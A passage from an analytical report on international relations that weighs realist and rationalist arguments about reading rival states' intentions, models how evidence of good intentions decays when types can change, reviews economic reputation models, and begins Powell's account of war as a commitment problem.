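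Goddard also argues that even conquest often fails to reveal a state's aims, since its motives can be defensive or offensive. In her view, established powers rely heavily on how a rising power justifies what it does. They are more likely to let it expand if it can present its demands as consistent with accepted rules, and may treat even a weak state as a serious threat if it cannot. On her account, a rising power can make large demands openly and still avoid containment, as long as others find its reasons legitimate.

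### Whether cooperation feeds the threat

One objection to Edelstein's argument is that cooperation can create the danger the established power hoped to avoid. Trade and investment make a rising power richer, and it can spend the money on weapons. Mearsheimer made this objection in 2001, when he called American economic engagement with China misguided and urged the United States to slow China's growth. China joined the World Trade Organization that December. According to the Takshashila Institution, China's economy has since grown to nine times its 2001 size and has paid for a navy that can challenge America's.

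The objection changes the calculation in the example above, where the later cost was 400 whatever the government did in the meantime. If cooperation helps the neighbour grow and raises that cost to 600, a government that does not discount the future should choose containment when the chance of hostility is above about 17 per cent, rather than above 25 per cent.

Edelstein agrees that declining states may come to regret giving a newcomer time to become a real threat, but he denies that they cooperated only out of naivety. Cooperation brought immediate benefits, while competing would have required definite sacrifices, possibly for nothing. A government can later regret a choice that was reasonable given what it knew at the time.

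This argument defends the leaders' judgement better than it defends the policy's safety. Mearsheimer could accept it fully as an account of why states cooperate and still say that they are making a mistake. He would then have to explain why great powers, which he assumes are broadly rational, keep making it. Edelstein's theory better explains what states do, but the fact that states often put off measures to protect themselves is little reason to think they should.

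Whether an established power should cooperate with a rising one depends largely on whether it can change course in time. It can end a trade agreement in a month, but it cannot take back the factories and shipyards that trade helped to build. Cooperation is therefore safest early in the rise, when the established power is still far ahead and could recover from a mistake, and harder to defend as the two approach equality. Much also depends on whether third countries would replace the lost trade. If they would, a state that refuses to cooperate gives up the profits and may barely slow the newcomer down.

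A government can combine cooperation with containment. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder uses a formal model to examine a declining state that adopts limited containment, short of war, while it watches how a rising state behaves. He finds that this gives the rising state less reason to fake cooperation. A hostile state gains less from a few friendly gestures if it expects some containment to continue regardless than if it expects them to win complete trust. Friendly behaviour therefore becomes better evidence of friendly aims.

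Yoder's mechanism is aimed at the patient expansionist, the type that Edelstein's established powers are worst placed to recognise. It is less clearly useful against a rising power that is sincere now and changes later, since such a state has nothing to fake. But the declining state would still have the forces and alliances it had kept as a precaution. It is difficult to keep the containment limited enough that it doesn't help bring about the change.

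## The view that the risk of change can be estimated and managed

In Yoder's model, the declining state contains its rival a little while watching how it behaves, assuming that it can learn something from what it sees. Many theorists think governments should generally treat uncertainty about the future this way. They accept that nobody can rule out a friendly state turning hostile. But they think a government can judge roughly how likely the change is and compare the danger with the downsides of guarding against it. The government may also be able to make the change less likely, or less harmful if it happens. Several of these theorists, including Glaser and Jervis, are realists themselves.

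### Possibility and probability

Realists agree that war is always possible under anarchy. Brooks (1997), in *Dueling Realisms*, divided them by whether they think states respond to the possibility of an attack or to its probability. He put neorealists such as Waltz and Mearsheimer in the first group. He called the second group postclassical realists and included Robert Gilpin in it. They think a state will accept somewhat weaker defences if an attack is unlikely and the economic gain is large.

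Brooks argued that a rational state could accept everything neorealists say about the horrors of war and the uncertainty of intentions and still keep fewer defences when an attack was unlikely, because defences are expensive. Worst-case reasoning is therefore an extra assumption, and he thought it explained most of what neorealists attribute to anarchy. He also found it ironic that neorealists criticise Hans Morgenthau, an earlier realist, for tracing conflict to a human craving for power, when their own theory assumes that people are unusually fearful.

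The two camps imply different rules for making decisions. A state that maximises expected utility weights each outcome by its probability. Brooks suggested that neorealist states behave more as if they followed the minimax rule, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is.

Suppose arming costs a state 10. If its neighbour turns hostile, the state loses a further 30 if it has armed and 100 if it has not. Its worst possible loss is 40 with arms and 100 without them, so a state that follows the minimax rule, which minimises the worst possible loss, arms whether the chance of hostility is one in two or one in a million. A state that considers probabilities compares an expected loss of 10 + 30p with arms and 100p without them, where p is the chance of hostility. It arms only if p is above one seventh, or about 14 per cent.

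The best reply to Brooks is Mearsheimer's 2025 argument about stakes. If an unarmed state would lose 1,000 rather than 100, it should arm whenever the chance of hostility is above about 1 per cent. But anyone who makes this argument accepts that probabilities matter, and needs to say roughly how likely the catastrophe is.

Brooks also pointed out that heavy military spending now can leave a state weaker later, because its economy pays for its future armed forces. North Korea has put military strength far ahead of its economy since the Second World War, as the Soviet Union did until the mid-1980s. Neorealists think states put present safety ahead of future strength when the two conflict, which implies that states discount the future heavily. This is hard to reconcile with Mearsheimer's worry about what China will want in twenty or thirty years. A state that feared a change in China's intentions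 in 2050 might do better to spend less on weapons now and more on growth.

The probability of attack also depends on material conditions, as well as on goodwill and the balance of forces. Brooks listed technology, geography and economic pressures as conditions that make conquest more or less worthwhile. For example, it is harder to profit from conquering a country whose wealth comes from skilled work than one whose wealth comes from mines and heavy industry. Some of these conditions change very slowly. If a hostile government replaced a friendly one overseas, it would still have to cross the same stretch of water to attack.

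Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, attacks the pessimists' idea of uncertainty more directly. He agrees that states can never be sure of one another's intentions, but denies that this makes intentions unknowable. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can put into numbers, as in a casino, from uncertainty, which they cannot, as when someone opens a new kind of shop. Slenzok points out that shopkeepers still judge what customers will want, and often make a profit. He adds that Canadians know, though not with certainty, that the United States will not overrun them any time soon. President Trump's repeated talk in 2025 of making Canada the fifty-first state somewhat weakens this example, though such talk is still far short of an invasion.

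Slenzok also thinks that Mearsheimer's premises conflict. Mearsheimer assumes that states are rational, which for him includes considering what other states prefer and how they will respond. States cannot plan this way if they cannot know one another's preferences, and if they can, a peaceful state should be able to show that it is peaceful. Slenzok finds the same conflict in Mearsheimer's commentary on Ukraine. Mearsheimer holds the West mainly responsible for Russia's invasion because the West expanded NATO, and in Slenzok's view this makes sense only if states learn about one another's intentions.

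This argument works better against Mearsheimer's claims about the present than against those about the future. A government may know enough about today's cabinet in Moscow to bargain with it, but almost nothing about the cabinet of 2050. Slenzok's stronger point is that people accept uncertainty about the future in every other part of life. He concludes that Mearsheimer's argument depends on treating a state's survival as so valuable that no risk to it is acceptable. A pessimist could answer that a bankrupt shopkeeper can open another shop, while a conquered state may never recover. But Slenzok notes that the United States, Russia and China, the kind of states the theory is about, have very little reason to fear invasion.

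### What it costs to assume the worst

The political scientist Shiping Tang argued in 2008 that theorists recommend only two basic ways of coping with fear of other states. A state can remove the uncertainty by assuming the worst and treating every other state as an enemy. Or it can accept the uncertainty and try to reduce it by learning about other states and reassuring them. Neither approach follows from anarchy alone. Slenzok reports that Tang called the worst-case assumption the "sixth element" of Mearsheimer's theory, in addition to the five premises that Mearsheimer lists.

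Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, explain why the first approach may not be safe. They split the security dilemma into two decisions. A government first has to interpret what another state is doing, for example whether its new weapons are for attack or defence. It then has to decide whether to deter the other state or reassure it. The other state may coerce a government that trusts it wrongly. But a government that is wrongly suspicious and takes a confrontational line may create hostility that neither side wanted, which Booth and Wheeler call a security paradox. Britain faced this choice in the mid-1930s, when it was unsure what the new Nazi government wanted. Confronting Germany might have inflamed German nationalism, but accepting its rearmament might have let it get ahead in an arms race.

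Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* contains the fullest argument that a state should take into account the harm that suspicion can do. He mainly argues that an insecure state may attack out of fear, so even a selfish state has reason to want its rivals to feel safe. An arms build-up can also lead an insecure rival to conclude that the state arming itself is greedy. Glaser does not always recommend cooperation, since a greedy rival may still need to be deterred.

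This changes the earlier example, in which arming added 10 to the state's loss. If the chance of hostility is 20 per cent whether or not the state arms, its expected loss is 20 without arms and 16 with them, so it should arm. But if arming frightens the neighbour and raises the chance to 40 per cent, the expected loss with arms is 22, and the state is better off without them. Arming is the worse choice whenever it raises the chance of hostility above one third. A state using minimax would still arm. It could not use minimax to choose if both policies could end in nuclear war, because their worst outcomes would then be equally bad.

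The record of states that tried to dominate their regions gives this view some support. Slenzok notes that four of the five attempts on Mearsheimer's list failed disastrously: France under Napoleon, Germany under Wilhelm II and again under Hitler, and Japan in the 1930s and 1940s. The United States succeeded, but its neighbours were exceptionally weak. Five cases are not many, and Hitler was hardly motivated by security. The list is better evidence that other states unite against a country that tries to dominate them than it is of what happens to a state that buys too many ships out of fear.

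### Rosato and his critics

International Security published a debate about reading intentions in its Winter 2015/16 issue. In *Correspondence*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) responded to Rosato's article from the previous winter. The other two critics were the political scientists Mark Haas and John Owen. Each of the four is known for a different argument that governments can learn something useful about their rivals. Rosato's distrust of indirect evidence amounts to a reply to all four, but it is much stronger against some than others.

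#### Glaser on military policy

Glaser thinks a state can reveal something about its motives through the forces it buys. Rosato replies that this won't work because weapons are too ambiguous and deep arms cuts are too dangerous.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, partly supports Rosato, arguing that a state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to prove that it is peaceful. When defence has the advantage, greedy states will also buy defensive weapons, so buying them proves little and a peaceful state has to make very large concessions to stand out. Theorists had expected reassurance to be easiest when defence had the advantage and others could tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Montgomery concludes that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when others can tell the two kinds of force apart and neither has the advantage. He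 illustrates his argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies.

Rosato's reply therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that arms policy can easily prove a state's good intentions. The possibility of change also makes reassurance riskier, because a state that has exposed itself to reassure a peaceful neighbour will still be exposed if the neighbour turns hostile. But Glaser only needs a rival's military choices to be informative enough to change a sensible government's estimate of the rival's intentions, and they can be even if each choice has several explanations. Montgomery's findings also give no reason to assume the worst, because if peaceful states find it hard to show that they are peaceful, the lack of a convincing signal is weak evidence of hostility.

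#### Haas on ideology

Haas studies ideological distance, or how far leaders of different states disagree about the right way to organise domestic politics. He argues that ideologically close leaders tend to feel less threatened by one another, partly because neither expects the other's example or agents to undermine their own rule. In his account of the end of the Cold War, American leaders came to see the Soviet Union as less dangerous largely because Gorbachev was liberalising Soviet politics.

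Ideology could be useful for forecasting because it usually outlasts any particular policy. A ruling party can change its negotiating position in an afternoon, but its ideas about who should govern generally take much longer to change. When a country's ruling ideology does change quickly, as in Russia in 1917 or Iran in 1979, foreigners are almost certain to notice.

Rosato is right that shared ideology does not guarantee peace. China and the Soviet Union were both communist when their troops fought on the border in 1969. Haas could reply that by then the two governments disagreed bitterly about what communism required, so the ideological distance between them had grown. That is a fair description of the quarrel, but it would be more useful if governments could measure this distance before fighting began. Still, Rosato's reply does not rule out treating ideology as one piece of evidence about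 the likelihood of conflict.

#### Owen on regime type

Owen argues that liberal democracies rarely fight each other because liberals trust states they regard as liberal, and because elections and a free press let them restrain leaders who might want to fight such states. By the time of the 1895–96 dispute over Venezuela's border, many Americans had come to see Britain as a fellow democracy, which on Owen's account helped the two countries avoid war.

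Owen argues that a democracy's leaders will have trouble carrying out war plans, even if outsiders cannot read them. Rosato is right that only a handful of people know the plans, but this largely misses Owen's argument. Unlike a leader's personal goodwill, a constitution also restrains future leaders, so it is evidence about future governments as well as the present one.

Owen's argument has a different weakness, which is that regimes can change too. Germany was a democracy in 1932 and a dictatorship a year later. A neighbour relying on the Weimar constitution would have needed to judge how likely it was to survive, and by then there were plenty of signs that it was in trouble. It is usually easier to judge whether a constitution will last than to guess what an unknown future leader will want. Old and wealthy democracies have collapsed far less often than young and poor ones. Rosato's argument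 about secrecy therefore fails for regime type, and his argument about the future succeeds mainly against new or fragile democracies.

A government may misjudge the risk from another state even if it is right that the state's aims are stable. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, debate how much China's official statements reveal about what it wants. Critics in the exchange argue that, even if Beijing's goals have not changed, it has moved faster and taken greater risks as its capabilities have grown, and they cite its overt clashes with neighbours. In this report's terms, China's type might be the same as it was twenty years ago while the danger to its neighbours has increased. To estimate this danger, a government needs to forecast power as well as motives.

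#### Kydd on trust

Kydd's approach is probably the hardest for Rosato to answer, because it does not require certainty. For Kydd, one state trusts another to the extent that it thinks the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state should cooperate when its trust is above a minimum that depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

In the game Yoder and Haynes used, with the payoffs given earlier, a security-seeker that would lose L if its partner exploited it should cooperate when its trust is above L/(1 + L). If L is 20, the threshold is about 95 per cent. A state may be unable to raise its trust in a rival that far, but it can often reduce what it stands to lose, for example by disarming in stages or keeping enough troops at home to survive a betrayal. If these precautions cut L to 4, the threshold falls to 80 per cent. A state that is sure of its partner today could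 then cooperate even if the partner had nearly a 20 per cent chance of turning expansionist before the next round.

Rosato can reply that great powers' trust almost never reaches the minimum. This is plausible when a single betrayal would be fatal and the damage can't be limited, but much less plausible for a trade agreement or a small troop withdrawal. To refute Kydd in general, Rosato would have to show that great powers' trust falls short in most of the decisions they face, not just that they lack confidence about one another's plans for using force.

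#### Several clues at once, and the future

In *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book, Rosato challenges six arguments that great powers can sometimes estimate intentions with confidence. The first is that they sometimes get firsthand information. The next three concern a state's declarations, interests and actions. The fifth is that several clues may be reliable together even if each is weak alone, and the sixth concerns the future.

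The fifth argument deserves more credit than Rosato gives it, but it depends on where the clues about a rival's intentions come from. If the rival's warm words, treaties and army cuts are all the work of one reforming president, they could disappear together when the president leaves office, even though a government may see them as three separate reasons for trust. Clues are better evidence about the future if they have different sources, such as an opposition party that supports the same treaties and an economy that would suffer in a war.

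In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) still argues that great powers are always in a security dilemma, and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. Glaser and Kydd could accept much of this. States can compete by replacing old aircraft or by racing to build nuclear weapons, and the difference matters greatly to the people who live through it. Brooks made a similar complaint about the claim that world politics is essentially conflictual, which he thought was accurate but left open how much conflict there is and why it varies.

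### Living with uncertainty

Booth and Wheeler accept the pessimists' premise, which they call unresolvable uncertainty, but they compare uncertainty to a house with many rooms, some much safer to live in than others. Two countries that have stopped preparing for war against each other and two countries with armies massed on a shared border are all uncertain about the future, but most people would prefer the first situation.

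Booth and Wheeler describe three attitudes to uncertainty about other states' intentions. Fatalists, whom they associate with offensive realism, think that states can never escape security competition. Mitigators think that states can reduce it for a time but cannot end it. Transcenders think that people could in principle build a global community of peace and trust, although this looks improbable at present.

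Most of the theorists in this section are mitigators, who need only modest success. They favour arrangements such as arms control, regular diplomacy and rules that require states to be open about their armed forces. None of these can stop a future government from changing its mind, but some can make the change easier to spot. If two states let inspectors into each other's bases, a later government that wants to prepare for war must either do so under observation or expel the inspectors. The other state cannot be certain what an expulsion means, but it will know that something has changed, perhaps while it still has time to respond.

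## How quickly evidence of good intentions loses its value

Inspectors can tell a government that its rival is not preparing for war this year. How much this reveals about the rival's intentions in ten or twenty years depends largely on how often states like it change. A simple model shows how quickly such evidence loses its value at different rates of change.

### A model with two types

Suppose a rival is, at any time, either a security-seeker or an expansionist. Each year a security-seeker turns expansionist with probability α, and an expansionist turns back with probability β. Let p be the probability, given today's evidence, that the rival is a security-seeker.

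The rival can be a security-seeker next year in two ways. It may be one today and stay one, which has probability (1 − α)p. Or it may be an expansionist today and turn back, which has probability β(1 − p). Adding these gives the forecast for next year:

(1 − α)p + β(1 − p) = β + (1 − α − β)p

The forecast stops moving when next year's value equals this year's, which happens at π = β/(α + β). This is the share of years that the rival would spend as a security-seeker in the very long run. A government that knew the switching rates but nothing about the rival today would have to use π as its estimate. Each year ahead closes a fraction α + β of the gap between the forecast and π, so the forecast for n years from now is:

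π + (1 − α − β)ⁿ(p − π)

If α = 0.03 and β = 0.02, then π is 0.4. These rates are invented for illustration. The table gives the probability that the rival will be a security-seeker, first if the government is certain that the rival is a security-seeker today, and then if it is certain that the rival is an expansionist today.

| Years ahead | Security-seeker today | Expansionist today | Difference |
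|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The last column measures how much knowing the rival's present type helps. It halves about every 13.5 years, the half-life of the evidence. The forecast falls more slowly. It is 0.7 after 13.5 years, halfway between 1 and 0.4, and takes about 35 years to reach 0.5.

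As in the earlier engagement example, a switching rate of 3 per cent means a 46 per cent chance that the rival turns hostile at least once in twenty years. The chance that it is an expansionist in the twentieth year is lower, at 38 per cent, because some rivals turn hostile and then turn back. The 46 per cent figure matters more to a state that a single attack could destroy.

In the model, if better intelligence made a government certain of a rival's good intentions when it had been only 80 per cent sure, its estimate for today would rise by 20 percentage points, but its estimate for twenty years from now would rise by only 7, to 62 per cent. Rosato could fairly use this against Mastro. But 62 per cent is still well above the 40 per cent the government would have to assume if it knew nothing, so present evidence is still quite useful even twenty years ahead.

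Whether 0.62 is enough depends on the stakes. In the cooperation game from earlier sections, a security-seeker that would lose L if its partner exploited it needs a trust level above L/(1 + L). If L is 20, certainty about the rival's intentions today justifies relying on it for the next year, but the forecast for the year after is slightly too low. If L is 4, the forecast stays high enough for about seven years, and if L is 1, for about 34. Evidence that is too old to justify a disarmament treaty can therefore still justify a trade deal.

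### What new evidence can restore

Suppose the government learns the rival's type with certainty every January, and each time finds that it is a security-seeker. The estimate for today returns to 1 each time, but the estimate for the following January never rises above 0.97, nor the estimate for twenty years later above 0.62. New evidence replaces outdated evidence, but it can't raise the long-range forecast above the limit set by the switching rates.

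Real evidence is noisier. Suppose a security-seeker behaves reassuringly in 90 per cent of years, and an expansionist in 60 per cent because it has reasons to pretend. A government starts out 50 per cent sure that its rival is a security-seeker, and then sees only reassuring years. If types never changed, it would be 98 per cent sure after ten years and 99.97 per cent sure after twenty. With the switching rates above, it would be about 93 per cent sure after ten years and could never be more than about 94 per cent sure.

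The two cases differ even more after a bad year. If types are fixed, one bad year after twenty good ones lowers the estimate only from 99.97 to 99.88 per cent, because the bad year was probably a fluke. If types can change, the estimate drops from 94 to about 73 per cent, because the rival may have changed. Recent behaviour therefore counts for much more than old behaviour when types can change. By the same formula, a government that knows only that a rival was peaceful twenty years ago should be 62 per cent confident that the rival is peaceful now.

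A long record can still be useful as evidence of how changeable the rival is, which the basic model leaves out. Suppose a government thinks α is equally likely to be 1 per cent (a stable rival) or 5 per cent (a volatile one), and the rival then stays peaceful for twenty years. If the government would notice any change, the probability of such a record is 82 per cent for a stable rival and 36 per cent for a volatile one. The chance that the rival is stable therefore rises from 50 to about 70 per cent, and the chance that it turns hostile in the following year falls from 3 to about 2.2 per cent. Twenty peaceful years under five different leaders would probably be better evidence of stability than twenty under one.

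### When the switching rates are very low

If neither type changes, evidence about the rival never goes out of date and the forecast is p for every future year. Types are fixed in this way in Kydd's model and in the experiment by Yoder and Haynes. This is a reasonable approximation if the decision concerns the next few months or if both switching rates are tiny.

If α approaches zero but β does not, π approaches 1. A rival that is peaceful today will almost certainly stay peaceful, and a hostile one will eventually become peaceful too. With α at 0.1 per cent and β still at 2 per cent, a government that is certain its rival is peaceful today can be 98 per cent confident that it will be peaceful in twenty years. A government would be foolish to base much policy on the pessimists' premise that intentions can change, even though the premise would be true of such a rival.

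If β is zero, an expansionist state never reforms, so π is zero and the forecast is p(1 − α)ⁿ. With α at 3 per cent, the forecast is 0.54 after twenty years and 0.22 after fifty, and it eventually approaches zero. The half-life of the evidence is nearly 23 years, longer than in the main example, but the outlook is worse. A government would much rather face states that can reform, even though evidence of good intentions then loses its value faster.

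All of these results depend on the risk of change being the same every year. In practice the risk is probably concentrated around successions, coups and economic crises, so a government that knows when its rival's leader will retire can do better than use a constant rate. The model also assumes that the government's actions don't affect α or β, but Edelstein argues for engagement on the grounds that they can.

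### Why reputations can fade when types are fixed

The rival in this model does not consider how others will judge its behaviour. Economists have studied players who do, mostly firms and governments that want the public to trust them. In some of these models, the possibility that a player will change is what sustains its reputation, though one might expect it to make a good reputation less valuable.

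Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study a long-lived player that faces a series of others who each play once, much as a firm faces a series of customers. In one of their examples, the firm earns 2 if it gives good service to a trusting customer and 3 if it cheats one. With a wary customer it earns 0 for good service and 1 for cheating, so cheating always earns it 1 more today. Customers cannot see what the firm did, only a result that is more likely to be good if the firm gave good service.

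Customers also think the firm may be a committed type that is always honest. An ordinary firm that is patient enough can exploit this by behaving honestly and collecting payoffs close to 2. Cripps and colleagues prove that it can't do so forever. Its customers will almost certainly find out in the end that it is ordinary.

The reasoning is similar to the bad-year calculation above. Once customers are nearly sure that the firm is honest, one poor result hardly changes their minds, so the firm can cheat occasionally with almost no damage to its reputation. But if it keeps cheating, poor results become more common than they would be with a truly honest firm, and customers eventually work out that it isn't one. The proof requires that customers see only noisy evidence of the firm's conduct. If they could see cheating directly, the first instance would expose the firm, and fear of exposure could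 keep it honest indefinitely.

Cripps and colleagues concluded that a model of lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing uncertainty about people's types. They pointed to earlier work in which types change, including Bengt Holmström's 1999 article on managers' careers. A manager in Holmström's model works harder than his pay alone would justify, because good results make employers think he is talented. This incentive weakens as employers learn how talented he is, but it lasts if his talent keeps changing, because they then have to keep judging it from his results.

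George Mailath and Larry Samuelson made a similar argument about firms in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001). In their model, a firm is either competent and chooses how hard to work, or inept and always does poor work. According to Phelan's summary in *Public trust and government betrayal* (2006), competent firms cannot set themselves apart from inept ones if types are permanent, but reputation matters again if types can change.

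The result concerns Markov perfect equilibria, in which everyone's behaviour depends only on the firm's current reputation. Suppose a competent firm always worked hard. If firms' types were permanent, customers would eventually become so sure of this firm that one bad result would make no difference, so it would stop working hard. Customers would foresee this and refuse to pay for hard work, leaving the firm no reason to make an effort. But if new owners might take over at any time without customers knowing, customers can never be completely sure of the firm. A bad result therefore always damages it, and a competent firm can go on working hard in equilibrium as long as the cost of effort is low enough.

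For states, this suggests that a peaceful government may behave better if its neighbours never take its goodwill for granted, because it then has to keep showing that it has not changed.

### Betrayal and recovery when everyone can see

Phelan's own model leads to a less encouraging result. Households decide each period whether to produce goods, and the government then either collects a normal tax or confiscates everything. A low-tax government can only collect the normal tax, while an opportunistic one can do either and gains by confiscating. Each type can replace the other, with fixed probabilities and without households knowing, so the government's type follows the same process as the rival's in the two-type model. Unlike Mailath and Samuelson's customers, the households see exactly what the government does.

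If types were permanent, a patient opportunistic government would imitate a low-tax one forever, because a single confiscation would permanently reveal its type. Phelan shows that it would not do so forever if types can change, however unlikely the change is. After a confiscation, households know that a better government may take over, so they will eventually trust again, and the government knows this when it decides whether to betray them.

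In the only Markov perfect equilibrium, an opportunistic government that has recently confiscated chooses at random, for a while, whether to confiscate again. If it always confiscated, one year without confiscation would convince households that a new government had arrived. The opportunistic government would then gain by holding back for that year, when few households were producing and there was little to take. If it never confiscated, households would trust it fully straight away, and it would lose no trust by confiscating.

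If goods are worth 1, cost 0.6 to produce and are normally taxed at 20 per cent, households are willing to produce when the chance of confiscation is no more than 25 per cent. Assume that governments switch type at the earlier rates, with the low-tax government in place of the security-seeker. After a confiscation, households think there is only a 2 per cent chance that the next period's government is the low-tax type. This rises to 8 per cent after two years without a confiscation, 23 per cent after five, 55 per cent after eight and 94 per cent after ten. As years pass without a confiscation, more households produce, until all of them do.

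At that point an opportunistic government confiscates immediately. Households put the chance of confiscation at 25 per cent in each year of the recovery, then about 6 per cent, and 3 per cent from then on. It never falls below 3 per cent because an opportunistic government could always have replaced a low-tax one since the previous year. If β were 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent, recovery would take 21 years, because households would have less reason to think the government had improved.

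Phelan thinks this pattern loosely fits countries that often break their promises. Their policies can be stable for long periods between betrayals, and they win back investors only slowly. He also notes that the model leaves out how trust sometimes falls before any betrayal, for instance when a government is heading for a fiscal crisis. The result also depends on the kind of equilibrium. If households could agree to stop producing for a fixed number of years after each confiscation and then trust the government fully, a patient enough opportunistic government would not confiscate once they had resumed production.

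The possibility of change therefore encourages good behaviour in Mailath and Samuelson's model and undermines it in Phelan's, largely because others can observe more in Phelan's. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, they see only noisy results, so permanent types lead to complacency, which the chance of change prevents. In Phelan's, they see every betrayal, which is unforgivable if types are permanent but forgivable if types can change. States make some promises that they can't break unnoticed, such as a promise not to invade, and others that they can, since a government may be able to hide a small weapons programme from its neighbours for years.

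### How rare change has to be

In *Reputation and Impermanent Types*, Wiseman (2006) studies a firm's reputation for toughness. The firm operates in many markets, and competitors decide in turn whether to enter them. A tough firm always fights a newcomer, while a weak one would rather let it in, and the firm can switch between these types. Wiseman finds that the firm can sustain a reputation for toughness only if types last for at least a minimum time. If they do, and there are many markets, periods without entry alternate with periods in which competitors enter. He suggests that a firm has to renew its reputation from time to time.

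The minimum makes sense in the two-type model. The gap between what others expect from a friendly rival and from a hostile one shrinks by the fraction α + β each year. If both rates were one half, knowing a state's type this year would not help predict its type next year, and no state would make sacrifices to prove its good intentions. If Wiseman is right, threats also become less credible over time, so others may test a state that relies on an old reputation for fighting back.

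Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, prove that when replacements are rare and the long-lived player is very patient, the player can expect to do almost as well as if it could publicly bind itself to its best policy. This holds at the start and after any history, however bad. Because the player may have been replaced, others can never rule out that they now face a committed type, so the player can always rebuild its reputation. But the chance of replacement must not shrink too fast compared with the player's impatience, or rebuilding would take longer than the player was willing to wait.

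This result is probably compatible with Wiseman's finding that even a very patient firm may do worse than it would with a binding commitment. The two seem to conflict, but Wiseman's firm keeps changing at a given rate, while Ekmekci and colleagues let change become extremely rare.

Other models cover whole markets. *Reputation-Driven Industry Dynamics* (Vial and Zurita, 2013) studies firms that enter and leave a competitive industry. Each firm has a small chance of an unseen replacement, and consumers see noisy signs of how it behaved. *Competitive equilibrium and reputation under imperfect public monitoring* (Vial) finds that in such a market each firm's reputation changes every period, even in the long run, while the overall distribution of reputations stays the same. The two-type model behaves similarly. Among 100 states with the rates used above, about 40 would be security-seekers in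 a typical year. About one would turn hostile each year, and about as many would turn back.

These results apply only partly to states. A customer who gets bad service can go elsewhere, and a household that loses its harvest to the government can refuse to plant another. Fear of losing their trust restrains the firm or the government. A state that conquers its neighbour does not need the neighbour's trust afterwards. Reputation can still restrain it if third countries are watching and can retaliate, or if the betrayal is small enough for the victim to recover. Reputation protects much less against a decisive surprise attack.

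### Signals from a state whose patience is unknown

International relations theorists have mostly asked whether a signal reveals what a state wants. In *A Question of Costliness*, Haynes (2019) models a receiver that doesn't know whether the sender's goals are compatible with its own, and also doesn't know how much the sender cares about the future. This makes costly signals harder to interpret, because how much an expansionist loses by pretending to be friendly depends on how patient it is.

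A friendly gesture is stronger evidence of good intentions from an impatient state than from a patient one, because a patient expansionist has more reason to fake it. Suppose an expansionist state must give up 10 units of benefit now to look peaceful, and would gain 30 in five years if the deception worked. If each year of delay reduces the gain's value to the state by 10 per cent, the gain is worth about 18 today, so the deception is worthwhile. If each year reduces it by 30 per cent, the gain is worth about 5, which is less than the state must give up.

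Haynes finds that shorter time horizons can make signals more credible because states become less willing to make sacrifices for a deception that takes years to work. Under other conditions, shorter horizons encourage hedging, which makes it harder for a benign state to show that it is benign. He also finds that uncertainty about both goals and time horizons can allow cooperation under more conditions than uncertainty about only one of them.

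We can use the numbers above to show one way this could happen. Suppose the receiver thinks the sender is equally likely to be a security-seeker or an expansionist, and that a security-seeker would always make the gesture. If the receiver knows that any expansionist would be patient, it learns nothing from the gesture and its trust stays at 50 per cent. If it thinks an expansionist is equally likely to be patient or impatient, its trust rises to 67 per cent. A receiver that needs 60 per cent trust to cooperate would do so only in the second case, but some of the states it cooperated with would be patient expansionists.

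Haynes illustrates his argument with Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II. On his account, Wilhelm had decided by 1890 to seek colonies and build a fleet that could challenge Britain's, but his government hid these plans and stayed on good terms with London until 1897, when it began to pursue them openly. The timing is odd, because the Second Boer War was about to weaken Britain further and a patient rival would have waited. Haynes thinks domestic politics made Wilhelm impatient. The Social Democratic Party was growing quickly, and he needed foreign successes soon to satisfy his supporters.

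If this is right, Germany's time horizon changed in 1897, exposing aims it already had, while its type stayed the same. To a British official, this would have looked much the same as a peaceful Germany turning expansionist. Anyone who estimated α by counting how often friendly states become hostile would probably include Germany, and the estimate would be too high. Hidden changes can make the estimate too low, since a state may turn expansionist and then wait years for a good opportunity to act.

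## Whether a possible change of leader or motive makes it rational to fight now

The most drastic response to a rival that might turn hostile is preventive war, fought while the rival is still weak and perhaps still friendly. Formal theorists have mostly studied preventive wars that start because a rival is growing stronger, but a few have also studied cases where the rival may get a new leader.

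### War as a commitment problem

Many theorists now treat war as a failure of bargaining. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, contrast this view with the older idea that states simply seek victory. Fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared. Suppose two states dispute a province, each would win a war half the time, and the war would destroy a fifth of the province's value. Each expects 0.4 of the province's value from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4. Theorists therefore need to explain why states in this position sometimes fight.

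One explanation for war is that each side demands too much because it is unsure how strong or determined the other is. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that this can't account for every war. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, and becoming more certain of them made it readier to fight. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Powell therefore studied states that know everything about each other and still fight, because they cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain.

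In his model, states divide a stream of benefits, one slice per period. Either state can fight at any time to lock in an expected share of all the slices to come, though fighting destroys some of their value. A state that is weak now but will be strong later can avoid an attack only by offering its neighbour at least as much as the neighbour could lock in by fighting now. It can hand over all of the present slice, but it can credibly promise only the part of the later slices that it couldn't take by force once it is strong, because everyone can see that it would break a more generous promise. If the present slice and the credible part of the later ones add up to less than the neighbour could lock in by fighting now, the neighbour attacks.

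Powell showed that bargaining fails when the rise in what one state can lock in, from one period to the next, is larger than the surplus that the two sides save by avoiding war. If both states are very patient, this happens when

Δ(1 − d) > d

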